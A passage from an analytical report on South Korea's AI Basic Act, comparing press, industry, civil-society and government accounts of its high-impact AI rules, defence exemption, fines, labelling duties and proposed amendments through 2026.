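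Privacy law already fills part of the gap. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which Chang and colleagues describe in an earlier chapter, lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or demand an explanation of it. This right covers an applicant whom software rejects on its own, but probably not one whom a recruiter rejects after glancing at the software's ranking. The second case is more likely at a company that wants to keep a human formally in charge.

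Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker from a small opposition party, supported the Act and proposed the term "high-impact AI". In The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, Lee argued that, in principle, regulating impact instead of risk protects affected people as well as users. A January 2025 column in the same paper, *AI Basic Act... Time to Move Beyond Regulation*, put industry's case more bluntly. It warned that delivery and taxi platforms might have to reveal how their algorithms work, and that the law could obstruct AI development "under the pretext of protecting human rights". A year later, on the day the Act took effect, ZUM News reported industry groups' view that the right to an explanation was largely symbolic. Campaigners would probably agree, but they draw the opposite conclusion about what to do with that right.

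The other complaint was that too few systems count as high-impact. Hankyung cited Hyundai Steel, which caused controversy in August 2025 by sending robotic patrol dogs round its Dangjin plant. Critics saw them as a tool for monitoring workers. The draft decree and its guidelines generally exclude surveillance technology that poses no direct danger to life or physical safety, even though the statute's definition also protects fundamental rights. The statute itself may also exclude the robots, because patrolling a steelworks does not obviously fit any of the areas listed in Article 2. One of the 2026 amendment bills would add AI that assigns or manages workers.

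Yang similarly argues that the list should name social security, because a wrong decision can leave people without enough to live on. The text is better on this point than Yang suggests, since the list includes decisions by public bodies, which would seem to cover eligibility for benefits. But a system in a listed area must also have a significant impact, and the government applied that requirement strictly. According to ZUM News, the government said in January 2026 that only fully autonomous vehicles of Level 4 or above, which drive without a human ready to take over, currently met the threshold. On that reading, no hiring or lending software qualified.

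### The defence and security exemption

Chang and colleagues call the exemption for defence and national security a "toxic provision" and attribute it to a request from the National Intelligence Service. They cite the agency's history of human rights violations and the army's part in martial law. They would have preferred the Act to cover defence and security systems, with special laws where necessary. Kim Yong-min attacked the same clause at the judiciary committee's hearing, and his colleague Lee Kun-tae said it seemed to have blown away half of what the law covered. Yang quotes this exchange from the minutes, in which a ministry official, Kim Kyung-man, replied that the EU's law also leaves out national security and that security agencies discuss such matters among themselves.

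Kim was right about the EU, and "half" was a figure of speech. His answer still left citizens with no rules they could read or rely on. The exchange also counts against Oh's claim that no lawmaker fought to protect citizens' safety and rights, though neither man's objection changed the text.

### Fines and the postponement of enforcement

The Act's critics considered the fines too small and too remote. Chang and colleagues objected that neglecting the high-impact duties carries no direct penalty, and Seungmin Lee concluded that the Act lacks enforcement mechanisms. The ministry defended this restraint as deliberate. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* summed up the ministry's approach in September 2025 as "minimum necessary regulation", with a period of guidance before fines. Financial News's point about lost trust only partly answers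 the critics, because trust is lost only if the public finds out about the breach.

The Ministry of Science and ICT said it would use the grace period to help companies take part in the system and meet their obligations. For people who wanted to complain about an AI system, the delay to investigations mattered more than the delay to fines. By delaying investigations, the ministry weakened a new power that Chang and colleagues, who were critical of the Act, had counted among its few improvements.

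Civil society groups went further, arguing in their *Korea CSO Joint Statement* that the draft decree widened the exceptions and relaxed the responsibilities of the state and industry beyond what the Act allowed. They might have hoped for the opposite, since a senior ministry official had promised in The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* to enact the law first, supplement it later and listen to civic groups as well as industry.

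AI Civil Action, a coalition that includes environmental, women's and digital rights organisations, says in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* that the ministry-led consultation excluded civil society. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the groups submitted opinions to parliament and could comment on the decree for 40 days. But the complaint has more weight given that five of their main demands, for bans, remedies, direct penalties, coverage of defence AI and disclosure of training data, all failed.

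### The newspapers and training data

Newspapers shared the last of these demands. MLex's *South Korean newspapers demand AI law revision over training-data issues* (16 October 2025) reported that the Korean Association of Newspapers, which represents most of the country's newspapers and news agencies, had asked parliament and the government to amend the Act before it took effect. The association wanted AI companies to disclose the data they use to develop their systems. It argued that the Act and its draft rules failed to ensure copyright protection and transparency because neither required this disclosure.

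A newspaper that suspects a company of training a model on its articles can't easily ask for payment, or sue, without knowing what the training data contained. The Act doesn't help, because its labelling rules cover what an AI system produces, and the outline of training data that a company submits when it asks for a ruling on high-impact status goes to the ministry. Chang and colleagues wanted training data disclosed partly for the same reason and partly to protect personal information.

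The demand closely resembled the culture ministry's failed request to the judiciary committee in December 2024. On 17 June 2025 Kim Ki-hyun and 12 other lawmakers introduced an amendment with copyright provisions, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to the Basic Act on the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*. The association's statement followed four months later. Asia Business Daily's summary of the changes parliament made on 30 December did not include a duty to disclose.

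Start-ups would probably have resisted a duty to disclose their datasets. Dataset transparency was already among their main complaints in Startup Alliance's December survey, even though the newspapers were objecting that the Act did not require disclosure.

Newspapers were reporting on a law that their own trade association was trying to change. Financial News published its editorial against heavy regulation two months after the association's statement. It is unclear whether that paper belongs to the association, or whether it or others mentioned the demand when they wrote about the Act. A trade group's position is not the editorial view of each member, and the timing alone is not evidence of motive.

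A paper can consistently object to vague criteria and to labels on creators' work, as Financial News did, and support a precise duty to list training data. The argument from cost is harder to reconcile with that duty. If small companies cannot afford the paperwork for high-impact AI, as the business press argued, they would also struggle to document every source in a training set. A newspaper that opposed the paperwork but supported the training data duty would have to explain why only the second burden was acceptable.

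By the summer of 2026, at least one proposal took the opposite approach. On 26 June, Lee Hun-gi, a Democratic lawmaker whose 2024 bill Yang classes among those that aimed to protect basic rights, introduced an amendment to establish that companies may use training data other than personal information to develop AI. iNews24's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (An Se-jun, 2026) presents the amendment as a way to reduce uncertainty for industry and does not mention copyright, so it is unclear what the principle would mean for newspaper articles.

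## Where the accounts disagree, and what the first months in force showed

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and foreign outlets mostly reported it as a milestone. *South Korean Law To Regulate AI Takes Effect* (2026), an AFP report carried by the Nigerian broadcaster Channels TV, quoted President Lee Jae-myung's announcement and mentioned South Korea's aim of becoming a top-three AI power. Korean business outlets paid more attention to labels and to companies' doubts.

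Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled*, published the day before the act took effect, gave the most practical account. It explained that companies could label AI output flexibly if it stayed inside their own service, but had to mark it clearly if it left the service, and that deepfakes needed a label people could recognise. BizHankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect* also mentioned watermarks, but its headline asked what the standards for high-impact AI were.

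Television coverage is harder to judge, because searches found no report of that day from KBS, MBC or SBS. Li Zhiyin (2026), in the Global Times' *韩国在全球率先施行涉AI指导性法律*, summarised Korean coverage for Chinese readers, drawing on Yonhap, the progressive Kyunghyang Shinmun and the news channel YTN. According to Li, YTN warned that South Korea was relatively behind in AI and that the rules might constrain research and creative work. The business press made the same argument, but Li's account of YTN is second-hand evidence from a single channel. Li also covers the three-year plan, the duty to inform users, the maximum fine and the start-up survey, without separating Yonhap's reporting from the Kyunghyang's.

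*South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law*, by Kim Dong-young for the Aju media group, was the fullest news report. It covered companies, people affected by AI decisions, and creators. On 13 January, sixteen organisations of writers and artists had demanded that the government withdraw its national AI action plan, which is separate from the Act. They said the plan would let AI companies use copyrighted works at almost no cost. Game companies complained about the Act itself, because regulators had told them that labels need not spoil a game but had set no concrete standard.

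The group's newspaper, Aju Business Daily, also published an editorial that day, *AI Basic Act takes effect*. It was more favorable than anything in Financial News, calling the law "neither premature nor excessive" and praising it for protecting elderly and disabled people. It said institutions that use AI would now have to answer for the results instead of blaming the algorithm. However, the draft decree had exempted institutions that only use another company's software.

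The editorial overstated the Act's burdens as well as its protections. It objected to "registration, pre-approval and prior inspection", although the Act requires neither registration nor approval. It also feared that wide areas of professional work would count as high-risk, but Kim Dong-young reported the government's view that only fully autonomous vehicles currently qualified.

### "First in the world" and "second after the EU"

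South Korea's law can accurately be called either the first or the second comprehensive AI law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is applying it in stages. South Korea adopted its law later that year but brought its duties into force on a single day, ahead of most of the EU's. Kim Dong-young described South Korea as the first country to enforce a comprehensive AI law and the second jurisdiction to enact one. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls the law the first national framework of its kind, which is also accurate because the EU is not a country.

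Other reports blurred the distinction between passing the law and its taking effect. *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* (2026), a version of a Yonhap report by the Kyrgyz news agency Kabar, described South Korea as "formally" enacting the law on the Thursday it took effect, nearly thirteen months after parliament passed it. The American law firm Cooley (2026) did not call the Act the first of its kind and described it as joining the EU's.

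The phrase "full effect" also overstated the position, because the ministry had suspended most investigations and all fines, and by late October it had still not adopted its detailed notices on two sets of duties. The EU's bans on certain uses of AI had taken effect almost a year before the Korean act. South Korea led on transparency duties for little more than six months, going by the dates Lee Kwang-wook gives. Its lead on high-impact systems will last longer because the EU postponed its own rules on them.

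The government proudly described the law as a first. BusinessToday's *South Korea Enacts Landmark AI Law* (2026), based on Reuters, attributed the claim to South Korea itself and quoted the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, calling the law a "critical institutional foundation". A January editorial in Financial News warned the government not to become so attached to being first that it ignored companies' concerns, and pointed out that the EU had chosen to go slowly.

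By the summer, Edaily was using the lower ranking for the same purpose. The headline of its six-month review on 21 July was about the tasks that remained behind the "world's second" title. The review contrasted parliament's continuing work on laws to promote the industry with companies' unresolved complaints.

### How much a breach can cost

Suppose a company with worldwide sales of 1 billion euros runs a customer service chatbot without telling users that it is AI. In South Korea, this is one of the three breaches the ministry can fine directly, up to a maximum of 30 million won, or about 17,500 euros at January's exchange rate. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act caps the fine for breaking its transparency rules at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. For this company, the European maximum is 30 million euros, roughly 1,700 times the Korean one.

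For a small company the gap almost disappears, because the EU applies the lower of its two figures to small and medium-sized firms. A start-up with sales of 1 million euros would risk at most 30,000 euros in Europe. For companies with sales below about 580,000 euros, the Korean ceiling is higher than the EU's. The usual comparison therefore holds for the technology giants but not for the youngest start-ups, which were the business press's main concern.

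If a company's chatbot tells users it is AI but produces unlabelled images, the Korean ministry can fine the company only if it ignores an order to add the label. European law allows a fine for the missing label itself. BusinessToday didn't mention the order when it gave failure to label generative AI as an example of a breach that leads to a fine. Kim Dong-young gave two examples of breaches that the ministry can fine directly, failing to notify users and failing to appoint a domestic representative.

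The practical difference was greater still during 2026, because the Korean government had promised at least a year without fines. Rights-focused critics saw this as a weakness, but Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, praised it. Sim Jae-min (2026), in Newspim's *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reported on 6 October that the company considered the Act a reference case for regulation worldwide because the first year had favoured guidance over punishment. The article also argued that differing national rules discourage investment and that regulators should build on international standards. Amazon sells cloud and AI services in South Korea and many other countries, so it gains from both lenient enforcement and uniform rules. Its praise is good evidence that a large foreign supplier could accept the law, but provides little evidence about whether the law protects anyone.

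### Deciding whether a hiring tool is high-impact

Under the two-step test in the ministry's guideline, an AI system must be used in an area the Act lists, and its impact must be serious. If a car-parts maker buys software to score 500 job applicants and sends the best 50 to a recruiter, the software passes the first step because the Act lists hiring. Lee Keun-woo uses a similar example to explain that this step depends on how the software is used, not on the buyer's industry.

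The second step depends on how the recruiter works. If the recruiter interviews the 50 and never opens the other files, the software has in effect rejected 450 people. Lee warns that a human signature would hardly make the impact less serious, and that a process with only an approval button may even prove that the human check was a formality. If the recruiter reads all 500 applications and uses the scores only to catch oversights, the answer could be different. Lee also advises operators to record their reasons if they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because the review itself is compulsory.

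On this reading, the scoring tool probably qualifies when the recruiter relies on it. But under the government's January statement about autonomous vehicles, no hiring software qualified. A supplier could find official support either for preparing a risk management plan or for doing nothing. The complaint about vagueness was therefore justified even after the ministry published its guidelines, at least for companies in the listed areas.

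The support desk's figures are consistent with this, although labels prompted more questions than high-impact AI. Of the 461 online consultations that ETNews reported on 28 September, 212 (46%) concerned transparency and 117 (25%) concerned high-impact AI. These figures count inquiries rather than companies, and a headline of 31 March listed in ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026) suggests that weekly demand had fallen to a third by then. The figures are therefore better evidence of which topics confused companies than of how many companies were confused.

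Under the guideline, a company that chooses an invisible, machine-readable watermark must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. Companies complained that this defeated the purpose of choosing an invisible mark. A legal source told ETNews that the duty should fall on the developers of AI models, who have the technical means to embed such marks, rather than on the businesses that use the models.

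The ministry responded to the confusion over high-impact AI by revising its guidelines. The Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026), an exclusive in a general daily on 18 September, presented the revision as a way to clarify companies' duties and reduce uncertainty. Its headline also included a quotation to the effect that South Korea could not afford to slow down. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told ETNews that ministry guidance was not enough. Sun argued that the criteria belong in the statute or a binding decree because people can reasonably disagree about what a serious impact is.

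In November the question was still open, and a more basic one had arisen about who counts as an AI business operator. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) ("how far does high-impact AI extend?") reported on a seminar at which Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, described a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. Because the bank provides customers with loans rather than AI, it could argue that it is not an AI business operator and need not tell applicants about the software. Kang did not endorse this reading and wanted the law to rule it out, because people who do not know that AI assessed them can hardly challenge the result. Kang also asked whether the listed areas cover insurance pricing, automated investment and personnel decisions after hiring.

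According to Kang, some companies were considering their own medium-risk category for services that might harm consumers but were not high-impact. This partly answers the fear that vague rules would only paralyse companies, although they may not have adopted the category.

### The October proposals and the summer's bills

The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, sent the ministry 19 proposals for changing the law. Park Dong-hae (2026) described them on 29 October in the Busan Ilbo article *사내용 AI까지 규제?* ("regulating even in-house AI?"). The federation's first request was that the law treat AI that companies build for their own staff and affiliates differently from commercial services, except for high-impact AI. Kang's bank would therefore still have duties under the proposal, even though the headline suggests a general retreat from regulating in-house systems.

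Several other proposals would move duties rather than abolish them. If a company turns a general office tool into a high-impact service, the federation wants that company, not the tool's developer, to manage the risk. Developers would have to hand over documents on risk management, explanation and user protection to the companies that use their AI, whereas under the current law they are only expected to try. An employer could then find out how its hiring software works. But the federation also wants to end the duty to publish these measures, arguing that much of the information is confidential technology. Rejected job applicants would lose access to that information.

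The federation's proposal would cut duties outright by limiting the Act's definition of generative AI to systems made to create text, pictures, video and the like. The Act's definition covers systems that produce output by imitating the structure and characteristics of their input data, and the federation fears that this includes software that only calculates a score or a probability. Drug companies also wanted a clear statement that software for predicting toxicity before clinical trials is not high-impact.

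Parliament had already received bills to loosen the rules and bills to tighten them. An Se-jun counted nine between 22 June and 3 August, two of which would change the labelling duty. Kim Woo-young, a Democrat, proposed exempting simple edits such as colour correction. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party wanted developers to add machine-readable marks and service companies to add visible ones. Ahn's division matches the federation's general approach and what ETNews's legal source suggested, and by late September a committee was examining a bill of this kind.

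Most of the other bills would add protections. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, wanted companies to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Agents act for their users, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reviews it. Chae Hyun-il, also a Democrat, proposed security checks before public bodies use AI. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party wanted to classify AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact. Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups the state must protect. On 3 September, ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) reported a separate bill by the Democrat Cha Ji-ho and 11 colleagues that would let people demand an explanation or a review of AI decisions.

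The federation's proposals and these bills largely address different issues. Companies wanted to know which of them had to do what, while the protective bills would mostly extend the law to more uses of AI or create new rights. Parliament could divide duties more clearly between developers and service companies and still add workplace AI to the list. The proposals and the bills conflict mainly over public disclosure and how many systems count as high-impact.

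The ministry had started a review of the law in late March, with about 50 members in three groups representing legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller team began drafting articles in September. An official at the agency that supports the review told ZDNet Korea that the team might write alternative versions of any article on which members disagreed sharply. The ministry planned to carry out the reform in the fourth quarter.

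An amendment passed in the meantime, but it settled none of these disputes. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported on 13 October that training data built in government projects would have to go to a public platform called AI Hub. The newspapers' association had instead asked for disclosure by companies.

The presidential AI committee then set a direction for future laws on 6 November. Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* that lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. The committee said ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties rather than add to them. This counts against the form of Cha's bill, though the committee allowed for quick legislation where misuse of AI threatens people's lives or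 basic rights and existing law is inadequate.

The committee also wanted to consider a separate law for defence and security, whose exemption from the Act had caused the sharpest exchange in the judiciary committee nearly two years earlier. ZDNet Korea mentioned this in its subheading. ETNews and the Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (2026) led instead with the government's wish for consistent laws that do not overlap.

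### The duties for high-performance AI

The coverage of January 2026 barely mentioned the safety duties for the most powerful AI systems. Kim Dong-young mentioned "safety obligations" without describing those for high-performance AI, and the editorials in Aju Business Daily and Financial News did not discuss them. Specialists gave them more weight. Eichen's analysis for the IAPP, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, treats safety requirements for frontier models as one of the law's three parts. The newspapers' omission is understandable, since no Korean model reached the threshold and they therefore had no Korean company's compliance to report on.

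Dangerous models received more attention from the summer. In July the ministry opened a draft notice on the safety duties for comment, and on 3 August Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party introduced a bill to let the state designate and manage models that seriously endanger national security or public safety. An Se-jun's report repeated the bill's premise that current law contains only general provisions on high-impact AI, but Article 32 already covers high-performance AI. The bill would still extend the law's coverage, because a model below that article's computing threshold can be dangerous too.

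The Busan Ilbo briefly reported in October, near the end of an article about the federation, that the safety notice was still not final. In November, Kim Dong-won described a government task force on superintelligence that is to propose ten additions to the national AI action plan by June 2027. Neither article explained what the Act already requires of high-performance AI or named a foreign model that might exceed the threshold.
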